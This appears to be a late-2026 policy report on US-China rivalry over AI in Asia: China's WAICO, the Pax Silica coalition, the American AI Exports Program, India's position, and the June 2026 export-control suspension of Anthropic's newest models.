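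At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised that China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also said it would open AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings and introduce an AI disaster-warning system in a number of countries. *WAIC 2026* (2026), from the Vietnamese technology site dientuungdung.vn, lists the groupings as ASEAN, BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Latin American bloc CELAC and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other members if China reserved every place for them.

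The organisation barely exists yet. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (北京日报, 2026). Three days later, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first country to ratify it and would push to get WAICO running (第一财经, 2026). The other member governments have so far only signed the agreement.

Analysts disagree about what China wants from WAICO. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks China wants to use it to normalize its approach to AI governance. That approach rests on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state controls the information and technology within its borders, largely free of international human rights law. He thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing any existing forum. It can train officials, set standards and build networks, and its members can then argue for the same ideas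 in more influential bodies.

Veronika Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Her comment appears in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak research institute CEIAS that also includes Caster's. She thinks it is a mistake to start with rules when analyzing WAICO, and she expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and models rather than documents. Her account fits the current evidence better, because Xi's promises are all of practical help and WAICO has not yet written a standard.

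The Chinese side has at least put AI safety on the agenda, while the American-led June statement on AI barely addresses it. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. Chatham House cautions that in China, human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Blablová also notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful behaviour than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by pressing developers to test more rigorously, but none of its three priorities requires this.

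### Members in Asia

By early August, eight more governments had signed, bringing WAICO to 37 members. SESEC lists 16 of them as Asian: China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Oman, Iran and seven members of ASEAN. In November, Guo gave the total as 38 and counted all of them as founders, but did not name the additional member. By one Chinese estimate, the 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for a large part of both.

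| ASEAN government | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Signed 16 July 2026 | Not signed |
| Brunei, Vietnam | Signed 31 July 2026 | Not signed |
| Singapore | Invited; still considering in September 2026 | Signed December 2025 |
| Philippines | Not on the August list | Signed April 2026 |
| Thailand, Timor-Leste | Not on the August list | Not signed |

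Some accounts leave Brunei and Vietnam off the list of signatories. The evidence that they signed is an official Chinese notice reproduced in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei sent its minister of transport and infocommunications to Beijing. Vietnam signed through the acting head of its embassy, Hoang Van Tuan, which looks like a deliberate choice to join without much ceremony.

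India stayed out of WAICO, Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reported in July. India had joined Pax Silica five months earlier, and its rival Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO. Japan, South Korea and Australia are not members either. According to India's World, no strongly Western-aligned country is a founding member, and none was expected to join.

ASEAN members are less clearly divided in practice than they appear in the table. Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia now belong to a Chinese organisation and also have trade agreements with Washington. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the different choices to development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships rather than to alignment. Singapore's digital ministry said in September that ASEAN had no position on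 either initiative. A common position would be hard to reach, since seven members have signed one text, two have signed the other, and both texts are vague enough for a government to sign without changing any policy.

### Chinese open-weight models in Southeast Asia

China's main asset in this contest is its AI models. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the Shanghai conference. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to write rules for AI would have little influence without such products. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly one billion times, according to a South China Morning Post figure cited by Chatham House.

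That number measures interest better than use. It is a cumulative worldwide total, so it includes old versions that people have since abandoned and does not show how many downloads came from Southeast Asia. One developer may download the same model a dozen times, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. Usage figures from a marketplace such as OpenRouter also omit anyone who runs a model on private servers. The download count supports the claim that Qwen is popular with developers, but it cannot be used to calculate Chinese models' market share in Jakarta or Hanoi.

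AI Singapore, a publicly funded research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The developers usually take an existing open-weight model and train it further on text from the region, which costs far less than building a large model from scratch. They based earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 they released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that already handled more than 100 languages and dialects.

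A month later, Singapore became a founding signatory of Pax Silica. The two decisions are compatible because the Pax Silica Declaration does not ban Chinese models. AI Singapore has its own copy of the weights, so Alibaba does not see what users type into a model that runs on Singaporean servers. But AI Singapore did not choose the data Alibaba first trained the model on, and further training may leave some of the original's gaps and political biases in place. If AI Singapore wants a better base model next year, it will again depend on what foreign companies decide to release.

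Governments elsewhere combine U.S. and Chinese technology in a similar way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNA's *US-China AI race* in September that countries were already running Chinese open models on servers with Nvidia chips. He said that developing countries want AI they can afford to run at scale, not just the most powerful model, and that open weights also give them more control over their data. He added that neither a company nor a foreign government can switch off a model that a user has downloaded. The June suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models had just shown that closed models carry this risk.

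The protection does not extend to hardware, since running a model as large as Kimi K3 most likely requires American chips that need an export licence. The protection comes from the weights being open, not from their Chinese origin. Chatham House notes that Nvidia has released an open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants lower barriers to American open models. But as long as the best open model is Chinese, a government that fears an American cut-off has a reason to choose it.

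### Chinese limits on foreign access

Beijing may also restrict foreign access to Chinese models. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. The motive appears to be national security, which is also the reason Washington gives for its own controls. As of August, the Chinese government was still weighing the idea.

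Such a limit would be less abrupt than an American suspension. When a closed model's owner withdraws it, every application built on it stops at once. A Chinese ban on new downloads would leave existing copies running, including those in SEA-LION, but users could not get later models. The leading model changes every few months, so existing copies would soon be outdated. They would also become less safe to rely on, because newer models get better at finding flaws in the software around them. A country would still need another supplier, but it would have time to find one.

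Beijing has evidently not imposed a general ban, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But the report named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, not Moonshot, so the release does not show whether those three may do the same. A ban would weaken WAICO, whose appeal is largely access to Chinese technology. Xi told the Shanghai conference that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity", and withdrawing the offer soon after would be awkward for him.

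Financial pressure may threaten the policy more than security concerns do. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone may copy. Price wars between Chinese labs have cut their margins further, and investors have sold the labs' shares even as the models improved. In her view, China could win the world's users and still end up with companies too weak to keep competing. Governments that build on free Chinese models are relying on someone to keep funding them.

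### The State Department's draft letter

Washington's answer to WAICO became public through a leak in mid-August 2026, when Reuters described a draft State Department letter addressed to all 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity. AsiaOne published the story as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote in the draft, urging governments to "choose deliberately".

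The letter's main condition applies only to governments that sign the Pax Silica Declaration, not to all 35 addressees. Officials described signing as "a commitment" that a government could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not mention China. The letter would set a condition of entry for the addressees outside Pax Silica, of which there were at least ten at the time, and was a threat of exclusion to those already inside.

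The wording is also open to dispute. The ban covers only initiatives that both duplicate Pax Silica and carry expectations incompatible with it. WAICO deals mainly with training, standards and access to models, while Pax Silica deals with supply chains, and neither has published detailed obligations. A government could plausibly claim that its two memberships do not conflict. The Pax Silica Declaration also has no procedure for expelling a country, although Washington could get much the same result by no longer inviting it to meetings or offering it projects. Reuters identifies access to joint investment opportunities as the main benefit of membership.

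Kazakhstan prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, and American officials celebrated it as the first Central Asian member, with large reserves of critical minerals. Outlook India reported that Kazakhstan's government hoped for investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure. Three weeks later, its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also attended the conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. As of August, no other country was known to belong to both.

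Kazakhstan probably joined WAICO because of its geography. It borders China and Russia, and four of its five neighbours are founding members. Refusing would have conspicuously snubbed the two powers it most needs to avoid offending, while joining had very few drawbacks. The same reasoning would apply to much of Southeast Asia if more of its governments wanted to be in Pax Silica.

China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would "stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". The State Department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. It is therefore unproven that any government received the demand in this form, though the leak made the message clear enough.

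Two Southeast Asian governments carried on as before. Singapore, the only ASEAN country known to face a direct choice, was still considering its invitation to WAICO in September. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. The declaration confirms Singapore's place among the coalition's core members but did not require it to turn China down. Vietnam, which is not in Pax Silica and so had no membership to lose, moved closer to Beijing in public. In September, deputy science minister Hoang Minh proposed three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China and spoke of trust among partners, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam proposes three areas of AI cooperation between ASEAN and China* (2026).

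### Whether exclusivity helps Washington

The American case for exclusivity is about trust, resources and bargaining power. An official told Reuters it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. Washington also hopes to deny China minerals and other inputs for advanced AI, which is harder if its partners cooperate with both sides. The third argument is that a government that can collect benefits from both powers has little reason to give up anything for either.

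The trust argument would be strong if Pax Silica's members shared secret chip designs or security data, because joint research with China could then leak them. So far, they have shared little such information, and the State Department was asking for an exclusive commitment to a text that requires almost nothing of its members. If the November declaration on sensitive technologies leads to common rules, the demand will be easier to justify, at least for the governments that adopt them.

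Demanding exclusivity also does not address concerns about Chinese technology. A country could refuse to join WAICO and still run Qwen in its ministries, as the Singaporean case suggests. Chan called it ironic that U.S. and Chinese systems are so easy to combine technically and commercially, and said that many third countries want to combine them. For him, the open question is whether either power will make other countries drop its rival's technology as a condition of access to its own. The draft letter did not go that far, since it concerned membership in WAICO rather than which models countries use.

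An ultimatum could also drive governments away. Blablová argues that fast-changing American policy, including the restrictions on Anthropic's models, may already make China look like the steadier partner. An ultimatum would reinforce that impression. It would also have the least effect where Chinese influence is greatest, because none of the seven ASEAN members in WAICO belongs to Pax Silica. Washington can offer them more through programmes such as AI SPARK, which helps Southeast Asian governments use American AI, than by threatening to exclude them from a group they have not joined.

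The threat could still deter governments that are already in Pax Silica. A Chinese official told Chatham House that Beijing plans to expand WAICO greatly, mostly with countries of the Global South, and Pax Silica now has Latin American members that Beijing might approach. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warns of parallel digital worlds, one anchored in Washington and the other in Beijing. For a small country that expects an American data centre, a place in WAICO may not be worth the risk. Kazakhstan is in a stronger position, because expelling it would deprive the coalition of a source of the minerals it was set up to secure.

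## The American AI Exports Program in India and Southeast Asia

The American AI Exports Program is the U.S. government's attempt to sell the AI stack abroad as a single product. A foreign government ministry that wants an AI service normally rents computing power from one company, licenses a model from another, and buys security and applications from several more. Under the program, American companies form groups that offer all of these as a package, and U.S. diplomats present the approved packages to foreign governments and businesses, which can choose among them. By November 2026, officials were calling it the American SI Exports Program, in line with the administration's new term for AI.

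President Trump created the American AI Exports Program with Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from U.S. adversaries. The International Trade Administration (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, asked for public comments that October. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reported that selected companies would get federal loans, government investment and faster export licensing. The rules Commerce published in April 2026 offered priority consideration for such help but did not guarantee it.

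### The rules for a package

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) described two kinds of seller in March. A pre-set consortium offers every layer of the AI stack to a whole market and does not need a buyer in advance, while an on-demand consortium forms for one deal and supplies only the layers it requires. Only pre-set consortia could apply in the first round, from 1 April to 30 June.

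The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group to have an "anchor member", an American company without a foreign parent, which submits the proposal and deals with the government. Other members may be foreign unless they are based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The ban also covers subcontractors and the local firms that install and maintain the system. For example, a Malaysian telecom company could be a local partner, but not if it were a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

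A package under the American AI Exports Program must cover five layers. The software company Salesforce leads one of the groups that the Commerce Department selected in November.

| Layer | Main ownership rule | Salesforce's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, storage, cloud and networking | At least 51% U.S. content by value, with exceptions | Its Hyperforce cloud architecture, running on U.S. cloud infrastructure |
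| Data pipelines and labelling | No supplier from a country of concern | Data 360 and Informatica |
| AI models | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions | Its own xGen models and other companies' models |
| Security | No supplier from a country of concern | Einstein Trust Layer and Shield |
| Applications | No supplier from a country of concern | Agentforce, a set of AI agents for customer service and casework |

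A "full stack" can therefore be a software subscription. Because the rules count cloud services as hardware, a customer in Jakarta could buy the Salesforce package without anyone building a new data centre in Indonesia or shipping chips there. Commerce had said it would interpret the layers "expansively" to get products that customers could use.

The 51% rule is harder to meet for companies that want to sell physical servers. U.S. content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. Taiwan makes the advanced processors and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, so a rack of AI servers might fall short even if an American company designed and sold it. Commerce treats the figure as a presumption, so it can still select a proposal below 51% or reject one above it.

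A model's owner must normally be at least 51% American, but a foreign-owned open-weight model can qualify if an American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. Commerce will not select any package that includes an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, so an American seller cannot match low-priced Chinese competitors by including Kimi or Qwen in its own package. Singapore's SEA-LION would be a difficult case because AI Singapore built one version on Qwen, and the rules do not specify whether a model built on a Chinese one counts as Chinese.

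### Selection and results by December 2026

The commerce secretary decides which packages serve the national interest, in consultation with the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. The program has no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners. Officials consider whether a proposal meets the rules, advances the order's aims, manages national security risks and follows suitable cybersecurity standards. An applicant must name at least one target country or region and its foreign competitors there. Its case is stronger if buyers there are choosing between American and Chinese technology and U.S. support could affect their choice.

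A selected group may receive introductions to foreign officials, a place at official events, priority review of export licence applications linked to a sale, and priority referral to federal lenders, which still apply their own rules. Commerce does not guarantee a licence, a loan, diplomatic backing or a customer, and it may support a rival American company outside the programme.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, Commerce announced the first 33 packages. Their 19 anchor companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Commerce had intended to decide on each application within 60 days of judging it complete, so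 the last applicants would have received decisions in September.

So far, 42% of applications have succeeded, so a place on the menu is at most a weak sign of quality. Thirty-three packages are also a lot for a small ministry to compare, especially since several anchors lead more than one.

Selected companies get access to government support but still have to win contracts. By early December, they had had that access for less than three weeks, so any deal they had closed by then was probably under negotiation before their selection. The on-demand round opened on 30 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). It may produce results sooner because it starts from a specific opportunity.

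A wealthy country may not need the American AI Exports Program. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a direct agreement between the U.S. and Qatari governments, announced in November, to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips. That figure is the value of the exports the U.S. government is willing to allow, and Qatar may buy a different amount.

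### The New Delhi announcements

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris summit, in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, led the American delegation and used the summit to expand the programme. The American press release appears in NewsX's *U.S. Promotes AI Sovereignty, Adoption, And Exports At India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios told delegates that developing countries were falling behind in using AI and should start with health care, education, energy, agriculture and public services. He also rejected global governance of AI, as Vance had in Paris.

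The National Champions Initiative was the main concession to countries with their own AI industries. Commerce promised to include partner countries' leading AI companies in packages designed for those countries. The rules it published in April were narrower, allowing a foreign company to supply most of the hardware, or the AI model, only "in exceptional cases" and only in a package for its home country. An Indian developer could provide the model for a package sold in India, but its champion status would not help it sell to Indonesia.

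The term "national champions" has since caused confusion. In November, the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* used it for the American companies that Commerce was about to select, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies would be the main sellers, whereas the February initiative was meant to include their foreign partners.

The U.S. Tech Corps is a branch of the Peace Corps, the American government's overseas volunteer service. Its volunteers are meant to help countries that import American AI use it in public services. A health ministry, for example, may be able to afford an AI system but have nobody who can connect it to its patient records. Whether volunteers can solve this problem depends on how many go and how long they stay, and the release gave no target for either.

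The Treasury Department also said it was launching a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI. The release did not give the fund's size. It also listed existing finance programmes at agencies such as the Export-Import Bank and the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation. Those lenders matter more to a seller in the short term because they can already offer loans, guarantees and insurance.

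### Diplomats, smartphones and AI SPARK

On 19 February, the State Department introduced a "concierge" service through which about 270 American diplomatic posts would help members of Pax Silica buy American AI, according to The Straits Times' *American diplomats to ramp up efforts to help sell AI in Asia*. The service offers advice and logistical help and is supposed to give trusted partners a faster route to the latest hardware.

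The concierge also promotes technical checks on where chips go. A seller would use cryptographic records, rather than a customer's promise, to prove that approved companies made and shipped the hardware and that it sits in an authorised data centre. This reduces the risk of smuggling for Washington but requires the buyer to accept continued monitoring of equipment it has paid for.

In Southeast Asia, the service covers only Singapore and the Philippines, because no other country in the region has signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The exports programme does not have this restriction, so Commerce can select a package for any foreign market.

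Only one of these offers, for smartphones, has a published sum. Under a scheme called Edge AI, the State Department invited phone makers and mobile operators to bid for up to $200 million to supply "secure, high-quality and affordable" smartphones in the Indo-Pacific. Proposals were due by 20 May 2026, and manufacturers based in Pax Silica countries would get priority. The department made any awards conditional on funding from Congress.

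| Offer, February 2026 | Who is eligible | Money announced |
|---|---|---|
| National Champions Initiative | Leading AI companies of partner countries, for their home markets | No separate budget in the announcement |
| U.S. Tech Corps | Countries that import American AI | No figure in the announcement |
| World Bank fund | Countries facing barriers to AI adoption | No figure in the announcement |
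| Concierge service | Pax Silica signatories | Uses existing diplomatic posts |
| Edge AI smartphones | Phone makers and mobile operators | Up to $200 million, if Congress provides it |

Phones belong in AI policy because most people in the region will use AI on them. Chinese brands have about 60% of the market in both India and Southeast Asia, largely because they are much cheaper. At a subsidy of $50 a phone, the full $200 million would pay for four million phones in markets with more than two billion people. The money could help a competing manufacturer launch a cheap model, but it could not close the price gap across the market.

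In July 2026, the United States added AI SPARK, which helps Southeast Asian governments use American AI. It fills a gap in the earlier offers, because most of the region's governments cannot use the concierge and the exports programme's benefits go to American sellers. By working with governments directly, AI SPARK can reach countries that want help with AI but would rather not join an American coalition.

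### What India and Washington gained

Washington left India out of Pax Silica in December 2025, when the two governments were in a tariff dispute. They announced a trade deal in early February 2026, and India signed the Pax Silica Declaration later that month, during the summit. The two countries also agreed on an AI Opportunity Partnership. Washington used the same name in June for its statement with 35 signatories.

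India's signing was a considerable diplomatic gain for the United States because the nine earlier signatories were all rich countries, which had made it hard to present the coalition as serving the developing world. India later stayed out of WAICO.

The commercial gain could be larger, but it is less certain. If companies build even a quarter of the AI data centres they have announced in India, they will need an enormous number of chips, most of them probably American. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* also describes India's capacity to process minerals as growing.

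India mostly gained eligibility to participate. As a signatory, it can use the concierge, and phone makers based there get priority in the Edge AI competition. Indian AI companies can seek a place in American packages for the Indian market. They may also be able to enter other markets, because foreign companies can supply the data, security and application layers in packages for any country. This suits India's large software-services industry. An Indian open-weight model could also be exported if an American company deployed and supported it.

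India also avoided a new restriction, though probably not because of its membership in Pax Silica. On 16 November, the day it announced the 33 packages, Commerce also announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the choice of countries to a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Singapore is on the list even though it helped found Pax Silica, so membership evidently does not protect a country from American export controls.

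India made few identifiable concessions in return. The Pax Silica Declaration is not binding, and India continues to develop its own models. At the time of the summit, Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, presented two models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained on Nvidia chips that the Indian government helped provide. They are small compared with China's Kimi K3, but they are designed for Indian languages and nobody abroad can withdraw them.

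The Indian government seems to want American hardware and investment without relying only on American models. That preference is compatible with the exports program, which lets a customer buy only some layers of a package, but it fits less well with the hope that one sale will bring a country into the whole American stack.

### Which sales need the government's help

Supporters see AI exports as a way to gain jobs and influence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that exports will bring manufacturing back to the United States and make American AI the global default. It also calls for better funding and stronger security guarantees. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute focuses on hardware, arguing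 that the United States supplies the world's advanced compute and should export it to everyone except China.

Fedasiuk's argument is strongest for chips, because Chinese manufacturers still cannot make enough good ones even for their own market. A country that wants to train or run a large model has few alternatives to American processors. The argument is weaker for models, because Chinese open-weight models are free to download. According to Lawfare, these account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter.

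American companies already sell chips and cloud services to customers who can pay, so it is not obvious what a government programme adds. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, tried to answer this before the Commerce Department wrote the rules. It advised the government to welcome every market but concentrate its limited support on "swing markets", countries where private companies may invest too little relative to strategic importance and medium-term economic potential.

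In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Teddy Tawil argue that the government risks taking credit for deals that companies would have made anyway. The Commerce Department lets companies choose their markets and has not told them publicly what foreign customers need, so they will naturally propose the products they already sell to the customers they already have.

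Under Winter-Levy and Tawil's alternative, Commerce and the U.S. Trade and Development Agency would find a foreign government, bank or utility with a real need and turn that need into a detailed request. American companies would submit competing offers, the foreign customer would choose one, and federal lenders would support the chosen offer if it was eligible. Washington would reserve this approach for a few strategically important cases. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that in many countries, visible U.S. government involvement would put customers off.

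There is no easy way to choose which export deals to support. Those that need government support are also the most likely to fail commercially, because a profitable project would have found private money. The United States has the most to gain in countries where a Chinese company could win the contract, but their governments also have the strongest reasons to buy from both sides. This describes much of Southeast Asia. Washington should expect some of its projects there to lose money and few of its customers to buy only from American companies, though this does not necessarily mean it should stay away.

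The on-demand round may address part of the criticism. Winter-Levy and Tawil approve of Commerce's plan to ask these groups for a business plan and evidence of a serious buyer, which were not required for the 33 packages selected in November.

*America's AI Export Strategy*, by New York University's Development Research Institute, calls for the programme to include telecom networks and take more financial risk. Networks are an opening for Huawei, which can sell a poor country a mobile network, cloud services and a Chinese open-weight model together. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told The Straits Times that few companies in the Global South need the most advanced American models. If he is right, expensive packages built around those models will sell mainly to governments and large companies.

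Helberg acknowledged in December 2025 that the American side also faces a risk, because any spread of American technology creates more companies that can compete with its makers. The programme limits this risk by excluding Chinese partners, but a successful Indian or Singaporean customer could also become a competitor.

### American technology as sovereign AI

Kratsios wants governments to see buying American AI as a form of independence. In New Delhi, he defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He advised countries to aim for strategic autonomy and rapid adoption rather than full self-sufficiency. He said that with American technology they could build on the best products and keep sensitive data within their borders.

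Self-sufficiency in AI is unrealistic for almost every country. Even India's home-grown models depended on American chips, and a government that waits for a complete domestic stack may go without useful AI for years. American companies can also offer local data storage. Salesforce advertises it, and the programme's rules require each group to describe its privacy and security measures.

The word "owning" only partly fits a customer of a closed model or a cloud subscription, which owns its data but rents the technology. Either the supplier or the U.S. government can end the arrangement. According to Lawfare, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 and restored it 18 days later. The programme does not protect customers against another such decision. All the benefits in the April rules go to the seller, and selection for the programme does not guarantee the export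 licence that a sale may require.

A government can come closer to ownership by buying chips and installing them in its own data centre, but the November chip rule makes this harder in four Southeast Asian countries. A Malaysian or Thai company now needs a licence for advanced chips, while a US-headquartered company does not if it meets reporting requirements. American cloud companies can therefore expand there more easily than local ones, which leaves the customer still renting computing capacity.

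So far, governments in the region have not relied on American technology alone. India has accepted the partnership and kept its own models. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and has a model based on Qwen, and most ASEAN members have joined WAICO. Triolo expects middle powers generally to do the same, since they can develop some AI themselves and do not want to depend heavily on either the United States or China.

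The American product that best fits Kratsios's definition would be an open-weight model running on chips that the customer owns. The programme's rules allow such a package, but the best American open-weight model still trails the best Chinese one. A government that wanted both ownership and the best available technology would have to run a Chinese model on American chips, a combination that no package in the programme can include.

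Many buyers will not hold the program to this standard. A bank in Manila that wants better customer service will compare price, quality and support, and it can change suppliers if one performs poorly. American companies could therefore sell a lot of AI to businesses in the region even if governments there never accept Kratsios's definition.

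## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, every customer of Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lost access without notice. The U.S. Commerce Department had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. The controls lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Washington had spent the previous year urging allies to build on American AI, and several of them had obtained Mythos only ten days before the suspension.

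### How Japan and South Korea obtained Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because attackers as well as defenders could use it to find software flaws. About 50 organisations, including large American technology companies, use it to find and repair flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The U.S. Treasury helped Japan gain access to Mythos. On 12 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met officials of Japan's three largest banks in Tokyo, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on their request for access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Bessent also met Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama that day. She later said he had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and companies access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining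 Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026), Katayama confirmed that her government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them and said Japan was "very grateful".

South Korea's science ministry told Reuters that it had worked continuously with Anthropic to get the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the state agency that responds to cyber incidents (The Korea Times, 2026), into the programme. Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom reportedly joined as well, so Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the memory for American AI chips, were among those that soon lost access.

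Mythos was a private company's product, and no export rule applied to it in May. Yet a U.S. cabinet member could tell a Japanese minister when Japan would get it. Allied access evidently depended on the U.S. government's goodwill before the Commerce Department made it a legal matter.

### From the executive order to the lifting of the controls

On the day Anthropic widened access, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. The order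 does not mention allied governments.

The scheme is voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in that section of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement. This did not strictly break the order, because the exclusion covers only that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. But it changed what "voluntary" meant for companies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that they now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'" and describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

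Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block risky requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received the Commerce letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

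Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

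| Date in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved U.S. organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved U.S. organisations; foreign partners still waiting |

The last row matters most to allies. From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a Japanese bank or a Korean agency, but it did not restore their access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on access for domestic and international partners, so official approval continued in practice after the legal requirement ended.

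It is unclear whether allies also lost access to the earlier preview version of Mythos. Lutnick's letter covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available. But press reports from Seoul and Canberra said local participation in Glasswing had been halted.

### The legal instrument

BIS usually controls exports by listing types of product, and a product's entry on the list helps determine which destinations require a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

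Commerce instead sent an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This letter did not go through an interagency review either.

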